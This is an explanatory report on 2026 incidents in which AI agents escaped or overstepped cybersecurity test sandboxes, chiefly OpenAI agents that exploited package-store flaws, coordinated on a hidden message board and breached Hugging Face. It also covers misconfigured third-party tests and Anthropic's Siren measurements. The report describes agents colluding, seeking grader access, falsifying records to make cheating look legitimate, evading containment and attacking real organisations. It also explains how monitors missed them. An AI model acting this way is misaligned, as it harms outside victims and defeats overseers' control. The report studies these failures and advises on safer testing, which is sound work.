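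Agents also attacked OpenAI's research network. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to gain administrator access again. Agents later reached OpenAI's cloud systems, where they altered the network boundary by creating new connections that may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet.

### The flaws by kind

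OpenAI describes six software flaws in its own systems in enough detail to sort them:

| First used | What was wrong | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | The store sent requests to the internet for agents that had no right to make them | Logic flaw | Internet access |
| 26 June | The store renewed a credential it should have rejected | Logic flaw | Control of the store |
| 8 July | The rebuilt store could still be made to send forbidden requests | Logic flaw | Internet access again |
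| 9 July | The store filed outside content under a trusted name | Logic flaw | A tampered copy of some test software, which apparently no run used |
| 13 July | The store processed a package before checking that it was safe | Debatable | Control of the store and its signing key |
| 19 July | The Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw | Other software flaw | Control of a machine that the store ran on |

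OpenAI doesn't use these categories, so this classification is approximate. The 26 May and 8 July flaws are confused-deputy problems, because the store had permission to use the internet and the agents didn't. The 13 July flaw is harder to classify. Security engineers usually treat unsafe processing of untrusted data as a separate class, but the program also performed steps in the wrong order, which is a logic error.

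At least four of the six were logic flaws, all in the store. The store kept running normally while agents exploited them, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would probably have missed them. The volume of traffic caused the crash on 4 July.

JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Some of the eight may have played no part in the incident, because OpenAI (2026) says its models found other flaws in the store during the review afterwards.

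INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one flaw in the store that became public on 27 July. Someone with permission to read certain packages could make the store request unintended addresses and return the response. The flaw scores 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity. That score may be reasonable for an ordinary company, but in a sandbox where the store has the only connection to the outside, a flaw like this defeats the network filter completely. A team that patches in order of severity score could easily leave it until later.

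After the July fixes, JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in the store that could let someone bypass the login check and become an administrator. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) says attackers were reportedly exploiting it by September. The affected versions include the July release that fixed the flaws credited to OpenAI.

### Four warnings

OpenAI had three warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face and another about a week afterwards.

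In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some disallowed internet access, but this didn't lead to a wider response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance.

On 27 June, the day after agents took control of the store, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and the agents carried on for another week, until the store broke down.

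Alerts like this are hard to judge during a test of hacking skills, because the agents are supposed to be attacking something. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate actions a model takes during a test. Someone who sees hundreds of alerts about permitted attacks may not give much thought to one about a forbidden attack.

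The 5 July alert got a much stronger response, but the responders focused on repairing and securing the store. Evaluations restarted before OpenAI understood that the agents had been cooperating and getting online for weeks.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the store's credentials at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the tool's credentials to interfere with it.

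OpenAI took another day to connect this activity to Hugging Face, which had found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July and attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system of unknown origin. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies didn't find out until 20 July that they had been looking at the same stolen credentials.

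The Decoder reported in July that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. According to dates OpenAI published in August, it realised this nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and about eight weeks after agents first used the store to get online.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. A page one day before the breach would also have been too late to keep the agents in the sandbox, because agents were back on the internet three days before they broke into Hugging Face. And somebody would still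 have had to stop the run, which nobody did after the alert of 27 June.

### Differences between the accounts

OpenAI's August technical report is a better guide to the escape than its first disclosure, on 21 July, which OpenAI had called preliminary. The July account was simpler. It described a "highly isolated environment" and a single zero-day, after which the models moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. According to the August report, there were several flaws, the store itself forwarded the agents' requests, and agents had been online as early as May.

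JFrog's dates are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event". By OpenAI's account, the store was rebuilt within a day of the 5 July alert but still contained the flaw that agents used on 8 July. JFrog's statement could be true if the two days began at a later event, such as the 19 July alert. Even then, OpenAI's main response was to cut the sandboxes off from the store and then remove the store from that environment.

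METR and OpenAI also disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises stealing solutions, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR's investigation covered little before 7 July and nothing after 13 July, so METR can't confirm what OpenAI says about the earlier flaws and alerts.

### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company.

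All six runs used test environments built by Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was on. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

In the most serious incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target and instead attacked the real company, getting into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

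The attacks mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The models didn't need a logic flaw in the containment code, and there may not have been one.

These incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three happened in April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had detected anything. Anthropic's later assessment describes a fourth incident, from January, which the first review missed because its search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

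Spot checks would probably have missed the incidents. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, someone reading 300 random transcripts would have had at most a 3% chance of finding one. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists this among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

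Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught them. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's estimate also concerns a monitor that reads models' reasoning, so it warrants some caution.

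### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. According to The Record, one of OpenAI's models reached the internet from an Irregular test and compromised a website that shared its name with the fictional target. This was separate from the Hugging Face incident.

Meta confirmed a similar case in early August. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given a model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that it changed the company's internal systems.

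According to Meta, nobody had intended the model to have internet access, but the sandbox wasn't blocking it. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the model had "gained unauthorized internet access", which could easily be read as meaning that it escaped the sandbox.

Irregular says that all its customers' disclosures after 30 July concern the issue Anthropic had already reported, and shouldn't count as materially separate incidents. Three companies' announcements may therefore reflect a single mistake, which would affect any estimate of how often sandboxes fail. But Irregular traces the mistake to one test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the unlucky company name, which is the focus of its post.

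### Moonshot's Kimi K3

A milder case involved Kimi K3, the flagship model of the Chinese startup Moonshot. The US firm Frontier Security was testing it in an environment built with UK AISI's Inspect framework. *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, a Reuters story published by Asharq Al-Awsat, reported that the model had escaped and bypassed the sandbox.

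Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes Frontier Security's own report, which says that the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, where developers publish code. The model found that it could reach GitHub through a connection the network settings allowed, downloaded the test's public files and read the answer.

Frontier Security and UK AISI disagree about who was at fault. In eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier Security calls the open connection a leak in the sandbox, while UK AISI says Inspect's users are responsible for configuring it. Inspect's Docker default raised the same question, but this case looks like a misconfiguration based on the facts reported. Anyone who allows access to GitHub also allows access to any answers published there.

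Another case from the summer fits none of the three categories. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. The model exceeded its instructions, but it didn't have to get past a barrier to reach the internet.

| Case | Why the model could get online | Kind |
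|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own sandbox | Unknown flaws in the package store | Logic flaw |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models in Irregular's tests | Internet connection left on | Misconfiguration |
| Kimi K3 in Frontier Security's test | Network settings permitted GitHub | Misconfiguration |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test | The testers gave it access | No containment failure |

No case in the table began with a memory-safety flaw. There are far too few cases to estimate a rate, and the table includes only those that somebody noticed and made public.

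### Bad setup or new capability?

Irregular says that its incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model, because the real website lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it. The company has an obvious interest in playing the incident down, but its argument is sound with regard to containment, because the models went through an open connection and a weaker model could have done the same.

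Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It has since revised that view, after concluding that the models were too ready to believe they were in a simulation and too reckless in pursuing their tasks. It still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

OpenAI made mistakes in its setup too. It gave many agents the same credential, ran a machine with a publicly known kernel flaw, let a run continue after an alert and restarted evaluations too soon. Avoiding some of these mistakes would probably have limited the damage, but they don't explain how the agents got online in July. Unlike Irregular, OpenAI hadn't simply got a setting wrong. It had already stopped giving new runs the shared credential by then, but the agents found another flaw in the store.

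OpenAI was testing models for their ability to hack, with some safeguards switched off, and relied on a complex commercial product from JFrog to keep them off the internet. That was a poor choice in hindsight, but the agents still had to find a flaw in the product to escape. Within about two months, they found several that JFrog hadn't known about.

OpenAI and JFrog also agree with those who see a new capability. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and JFrog says that AI models are becoming "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". JFrog has reasons to stress the attackers' skill, since the flaws were in its product. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" threshold of cyber capability.

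It's less clear how hard the flaws were to find. Programs that fetch things on a user's behalf are well known for sending requests they shouldn't, and a good human tester might have found the same flaws if OpenAI had asked them to treat the store as part of the sandbox's boundary. The agents also had a lot of resources. METR says OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and JFrog puts the computing time behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours. The message board let agents build on each other's discoveries. The research model behind most of the activity had also trained during the weeks when agents were already using the store to get online, so it may have learned that the store was worth attacking.

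The incident shows that a large group of agents can find unknown logic flaws in real containment code, but not how likely a single agent is to succeed in one run. Trail of Bits' virtual-machine experiment is better evidence of what one agent can do.

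## When do models try to get past containment?

Models have mostly tried to get past containment when they were stuck on a task and had a long time to keep trying. They seem to have been trying to get a better score, using habits that training had rewarded. Nobody has found a model that tried to escape for its own sake, but the methods used so far could miss such a model.

A model's propensity is how often it attempts something in given conditions. The chance that a run ends in an escape is the chance that the model tries to escape, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Models in SandboxEscapeBench are instructed to escape, so the benchmark measures only the chance of success.

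### Impossible tasks and long runs

In each ExploitGym task, the agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks can't be done. OpenAI reviewed its results and found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

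METR reports a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who think 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. Both figures could be right. OpenAI's version of the test apparently checked only the flag, so models may have exploited some of those targets another way.

OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can get, and agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the message board. This effect is hard to separate from that of impossible tasks, because agents stop when they solve a task but keep looking around if it's impossible. OpenAI's figures don't show whether a solvable task that takes several days would lead to as much probing.

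Short tests would probably miss much of this behaviour. The agent that started the main message board in July sent its first message about seven hours after discovering it could leave entries in the package store. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Habits from training

OpenAI also searched the reasoning its models had written during training. In one of the runs that produced the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, out-of-bounds probing became more frequent as training went on.

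Training rewarded some of this probing, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. In another, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by studying its behaviour. Instead, it found a flaw in the setup, got hold of the program and copied it.

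OpenAI says agents probed most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Its research model also looked for other network routes when the first one it tried was refused. OpenAI has too many training exercises to ensure that each has an intended solution.

The message board had precedents in training too. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes for each other in shared systems, and training reinforced this too. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run OpenAI studied, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

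This is good evidence that the habits existed before July, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused them. OpenAI hasn't reported training a second model without the faulty exercises for comparison. Anthropic looked for a similar cause to explain why Mythos 5 readily explained away signs that it was on the real internet. It found examples of such reasoning in training, but they didn't become more common as training continued, and Anthropic didn't identify a single cause.

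### OpenAI's comparison with its products

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the instructions and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) used in OpenAI's products. The baseline used the shorter, more generic instructions typical of research runs.

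That is a large effect, but OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often the better-instructed model still attacked. If the baseline was 5% of runs, one percent of that would be one run in 2,000, or ten agents in an experiment with 20,000. In July, a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

OpenAI also changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. It calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another, and it doesn't name the model it tested. That model may not have been the research model, since OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July.

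The biggest limitation of the comparison is that it describes models as customers use them, while the agents that escaped were in research runs without many of the usual safeguards.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

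The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the research model themselves, although it accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This is a serious limitation because GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took a while to spot and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. It had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind the other 5% of agents. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but can't rule that out.

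The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board were probably no more than 6% of those OpenAI had launched. But of 533 agents already on the board before the attack began, over 90% took part in the attack. The same model behaved very differently depending on whether it had found the board, so a model's propensity to attack isn't fixed.

According to METR, the agents worked out within four hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, long before they attacked Hugging Face. Submitting the flag would apparently have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, including by experimenting with falsifying their own records.

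METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
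| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The grader was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The two leading reasons are also hard to tell apart, because an agent might want old records to see how the grader had treated them.

The agents generally knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, although one agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

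### How often Claude models overstep

Anthropic recreated parts of its own and other companies' incidents to compare its models. One test was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate on real systems may differ.

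Anthropic also restarted the models partway through the original incidents and changed what they could see. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 carried on when the signs that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of the UK AISI test that gave it internet access. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack*.

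All of these were hacking exercises, in which the goal is to break into things. Anthropic's newest test, Siren, by contrast, gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the agent finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

The test has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task may stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but it never tells the agent to leave the sandbox or permits it to use the bait. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first, and the models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

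Siren counts reaching outside separately from misaligned use, which means using what is there without a reasonable claim to authorisation:

| Model | Misaligned use |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The models in the last row still crossed the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Misuse has become much rarer, but attempts to cross the boundary remain common. For an operator who relies on the sandbox to keep an agent away from confidential files, the 21% to 32% figure may matter more than the misuse rate, because an agent can see something it shouldn't without misusing it.

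Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better, though it thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped. Siren's scenarios are meant to be tempting, so its rates don't measure how often agents leave their sandboxes in normal use.

### Score, habit or escape?

These attempts have three possible explanations. A model may be pursuing a score and treat the sandbox as an obstacle. It may be repeating habits that worked in training, whether or not they help with the current task. Or its goal may be escape itself, and it may use the task as an opportunity.

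The evidence best supports the explanation that models try to get past containment in pursuit of a score. This explains why the great majority of the agents on OpenAI's message board had unsolved tasks, and why many of them sought information about the grader. It also fits Anthropic's incidents, in which the models worked only on the exercises they had been set.

The pursuit of high scores doesn't explain every case. Some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for others. Many of them believed their score was already lost, so they sacrificed little, but at least one still had a very large budget left. Others joined the attack on Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help. Habit is a better explanation for these cases, given that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate and had sometimes rewarded them for probing. The two explanations are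 compatible, since training that rewards high scores also reinforces whatever habits produce them.

A model trying to escape for its own sake should sometimes leave its sandbox even when its task is easy, stay outside after finishing the task, or hide its actions from people. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by humans, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents.

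Neither finding rules out such a goal, because both depend heavily on what the models wrote about their reasons. Anthropic had to revise its July view of its own incidents because it had taken Claude's statements about being in a simulation at face value. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

OpenAI attributes the later attack on its own cloud systems to attempts to solve the tests, but METR didn't examine that attack.

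Siren can't settle the question either, because it always places something useful outside the sandbox. A more direct test would give a model a task it can easily finish and an open way out of the sandbox, with nothing outside that would help. If the model left anyway, it probably wouldn't be pursuing a score, though it could still be acting out of habit.

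## How can containment be tested safely?

A safe containment test puts the sandbox inside a second barrier that doesn't share its weaknesses, and keeps anything valuable or public out of reach if the sandbox fails. Testers also need to decide beforehand what they are measuring and how they will recognise an escape, since exploiting a logic flaw may leave no obvious trace. Even if no agent escapes in 300 independent runs, the true escape rate could be about 1%, or 100 escapes in 10,000 runs.

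### Choosing what to measure

Testers need separate setups to test whether a model can find an unknown flaw, whether it can exploit a known one, and whether it tries to escape when nobody has asked it to.

To measure how well a model finds flaws, testers can give it the source code and a disposable copy of the sandbox or monitor and ask for a report. This is the safest kind of test because the model doesn't have to break out of anything. To test whether the model can exploit a flaw, they need a real barrier with something behind it for the model to reach, as in SandboxEscapeBench. To measure how likely a model is to try to escape on its own, testers give it an ordinary task and don't mention escape, as Anthropic does in Siren.

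How often a model tries to escape and how often its attempts succeed are separate questions, and a good result on one can be mistaken for a good result on the other. Suppose a model does 300 ordinary tasks, tries to get out of the sandbox in six of them and fails each time. It has no escapes in 300 runs, but it made only six attempts, and six failures are compatible (at 95% confidence) with a success rate of up to 39% per attempt. If a later model were no more skilled but tried in half of its runs, it could escape in about one run in five.

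Testers should also specify which boundary they are testing. UK AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation by the tools a model may use, its access to the host machine and its access to the network. A sandbox can be strong on one of these measures and weak on another. For example, OpenAI's agents first got online through the package store more than six weeks before one of them took over the virtual machine around its sandbox.

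### Recognising an escape without a crash

A sandbox with a logic flaw usually keeps running after an agent exploits it. The most general way to detect this is to write down the security invariants and attach a check to each one. For example:

| Invariant | Check |
|---|---|
| No agent can read files on the host | Put a random string in a host file and search everything the agent produces for it |
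| No sandbox can reach the internet | Place a server just beyond the network filter and record every connection to it |
| No run can read another run's data | Give each run its own random string and look for strings in the wrong run |
| No command runs without the monitor's verdict | Compare the operating system's record of commands with the monitor's record of verdicts |
| A broken control refuses requests | Switch off each control in turn and confirm that requests fail |

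These checks don't depend on how the agent got through, so they work for flaws nobody has thought of. Using separate strings for each run could have exposed the message board in OpenAI's package store as soon as one agent passed its files to another.

The strings should be new for every run, because a model might remember an old one. The program that looks for them has to run outside the sandbox, where an agent that controls the machine can't alter its records. A plain text search would miss a string that the agent had compressed or encoded, so it helps to also log access to the files that hold the strings. Testers can also place strings at several depths, such as outside the container, outside the virtual machine and past the network filter, to see how far each agent got.

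Testers can also make the opposite mistake and count an escape that didn't happen. METR points out that some controls that an ordinary container locks down appear open inside gVisor, the substitute kernel. These controls are imitations, so changing them doesn't affect the host. METR advises scoring a breakout test by whether the agent reached the host, regardless of how exposed the sandbox looks from inside.

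Some failures don't break any rule that a program can check. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately enabled. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The instructions hadn't said what the agents must not do online, so staff had to judge which actions were out of scope, using automated scans and expert reading of the transcripts. A written scope would have left less room for disagreement. The security technologist Bruce Schneier agreed that the behaviour went beyond the assignment but said it broke no explicit prohibition, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

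Experts need to review a monitor's verdicts too. If they read only its alarms, they will learn how many were false. To estimate how much the monitor misses, they also have to read a random sample of the actions it approved.

### Where the test flaws come from

If testers plant a flaw, they know the right answer and can count misses as well as successes. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, as the synthetic bugs were in the fuzzing experiment by Bundt and colleagues. Published real flaws are more representative, but the models' training data may include descriptions of them.

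OpenAI dealt with the training problem by using flaws disclosed in the previous few months, and UK AISI keeps some of its tasks private. Another option is to undo a past repair in code that was never public. Görz and colleagues found that one small change is often enough to bring back a repaired flaw, so this should produce realistic flaws without much work. An evaluation team could do this with the repair history of its own network filter, but it should use a disposable copy, because planting a flaw in the working filter would make that filter vulnerable.

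Testers can also plant nothing and test the software as it is, as Trail of Bits did. This is closest to real conditions, but if the agent finds nothing, they can't tell whether the software is sound or the agent missed something. Comparing two separate audits gives a rough idea. Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. If the audits find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws appear in both, the total number is about

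N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if one audit finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and they share 10, the estimated total is 30. The audits found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is easy for one model to find tends to be easy for another, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

### Containing the test itself

SandboxEscapeBench uses a virtual machine as its outer layer. A second container would have added little protection, because both containers would share a kernel. Two barriers that each fail in 1% of runs will both fail in about one run in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but in one run in 100 if the same flaw opens both.

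A test of the hypervisor should use a separate physical machine as the outer layer. That machine should be on its own network and hold no real credentials or anything else of value. In every round of Trail of Bits' experiment, the agent either froze the host or escaped to it.

Testers should check every network path before a run. METR says its platform doesn't yet run an automatic escape probe before a cyber evaluation. It tells operators to read the final network settings and confirm that they allow only the intended destinations, and warns that its default system's protections don't automatically apply with other sandbox providers.

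Reading the settings can reveal a misconfiguration but not a logic flaw, such as a package store that forwards requests it should refuse. Testers should therefore also try to reach a server they own from inside the sandbox, both directly and through each supporting service. A short script can do this, and the test should start only if every attempt fails. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests that went wrong had run without configured isolation controls. A single attempted connection would have revealed that the controls were missing.

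Testers also need to check that fictional targets don't match real ones. Irregular normally checks its invented company names, but it missed the little-known website that its models attacked. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Testers could also use a domain ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real website can use it, though this makes the exercise look less realistic.

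Tasks should be solvable, since agents probe more when they are stuck. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish without going out of scope. UK AISI is adding checks that the intended solution works. These checks wouldn't have prevented every case, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Researchers who study agents' propensity to overstep may want to set an impossible task on purpose, in which case they should contain the agent more tightly than usual.

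Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a run without first persuading the team that wants the results. During OpenAI's incident, staff traced an alert to the run behind it and let the run continue. UK AISI responded much faster. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. But agents had been acting out of scope since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and UK AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

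OpenAI now aims to alert its security team within 30 minutes of abnormal behaviour, as 杨 reports in *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*. The person who gets the alert should have a list of events that end a run automatically. The list should include contact with an outside address, a random string appearing in the wrong run and a crash of the host.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose 300 agents try to escape and none succeeds. If each has the same probability p of escaping and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

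(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the test can't rule out an escape rate of about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. For n clean runs, 3/n is a good approximation to the limit:

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Escapes at that rate in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a single escape would be unacceptable, even 30,000 test runs without one are too few. To be 95% confident that the chance of any escape in 10,000 runs is at most 5%, testers would need about 580,000 clean runs.

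Pre-release tests are much smaller than that. Irregular says it typically runs thousands of simulations or more, often within 48 to 72 hours. If one simulation in 10,000 led to an incident, a batch of 3,000 would have a 26% chance of producing at least one.

The limit also applies only to runs like those in the test. If an escape needs a larger token budget than the test allows, more runs at the same budget won't reveal it. A new model can make an old result obsolete, as GPT-6 Astra did when it broke into UK AISI's Zero Energy network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability, so a model that fails a test may still be able to do the task.

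Test runs are not independent if agents share discoveries. UK AISI's runs were meant to be separate, but one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models used an access token that another company's model had left in public.

If agents can share what they find, one escape can lead to many. Suppose each of 10,000 agents works alone and has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. There is a 63% chance that at least one escapes, and the average number of escapes is one. If the agents can communicate, the first to find a way out may tell the others, and thousands could follow. They can also combine partial discoveries that would be useless to any one of them, which raises the chance of a first escape.

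If agents share information during the test, finding no escapes is also weaker evidence that containment works. Suppose the 300 runs form 20 groups, and the agents in each group always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all follow the same bad advice. The test then amounts to 20 trials, which can't rule out an escape rate of 14% per group.

Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by counting near misses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a near miss as an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Frozen hosts and blocked connections could qualify. If 300 runs produced no escapes but 40 frozen hosts, the operator should be much more worried than if all 300 had been uneventful.

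### Should test environments connect to the internet?

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to the live internet to be realistic, because real attackers use it. According to 杨, Lahav says that useful benchmarks need conditions as close as possible to the threat they are meant to measure. UK AISI had similarly connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would.

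The main objection to testing models on the internet is that it may harm people who never agreed to take part. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls keeping models offline during tests a matter of "basic control measures". Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, says that models are already being tested on the internet, deliberately or not, and that the damage is done. He doubts that anyone can reverse this.

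The amount of harm is unknown. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, thinks there may be victims nobody has heard of. In August, Irregular wouldn't say whether other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

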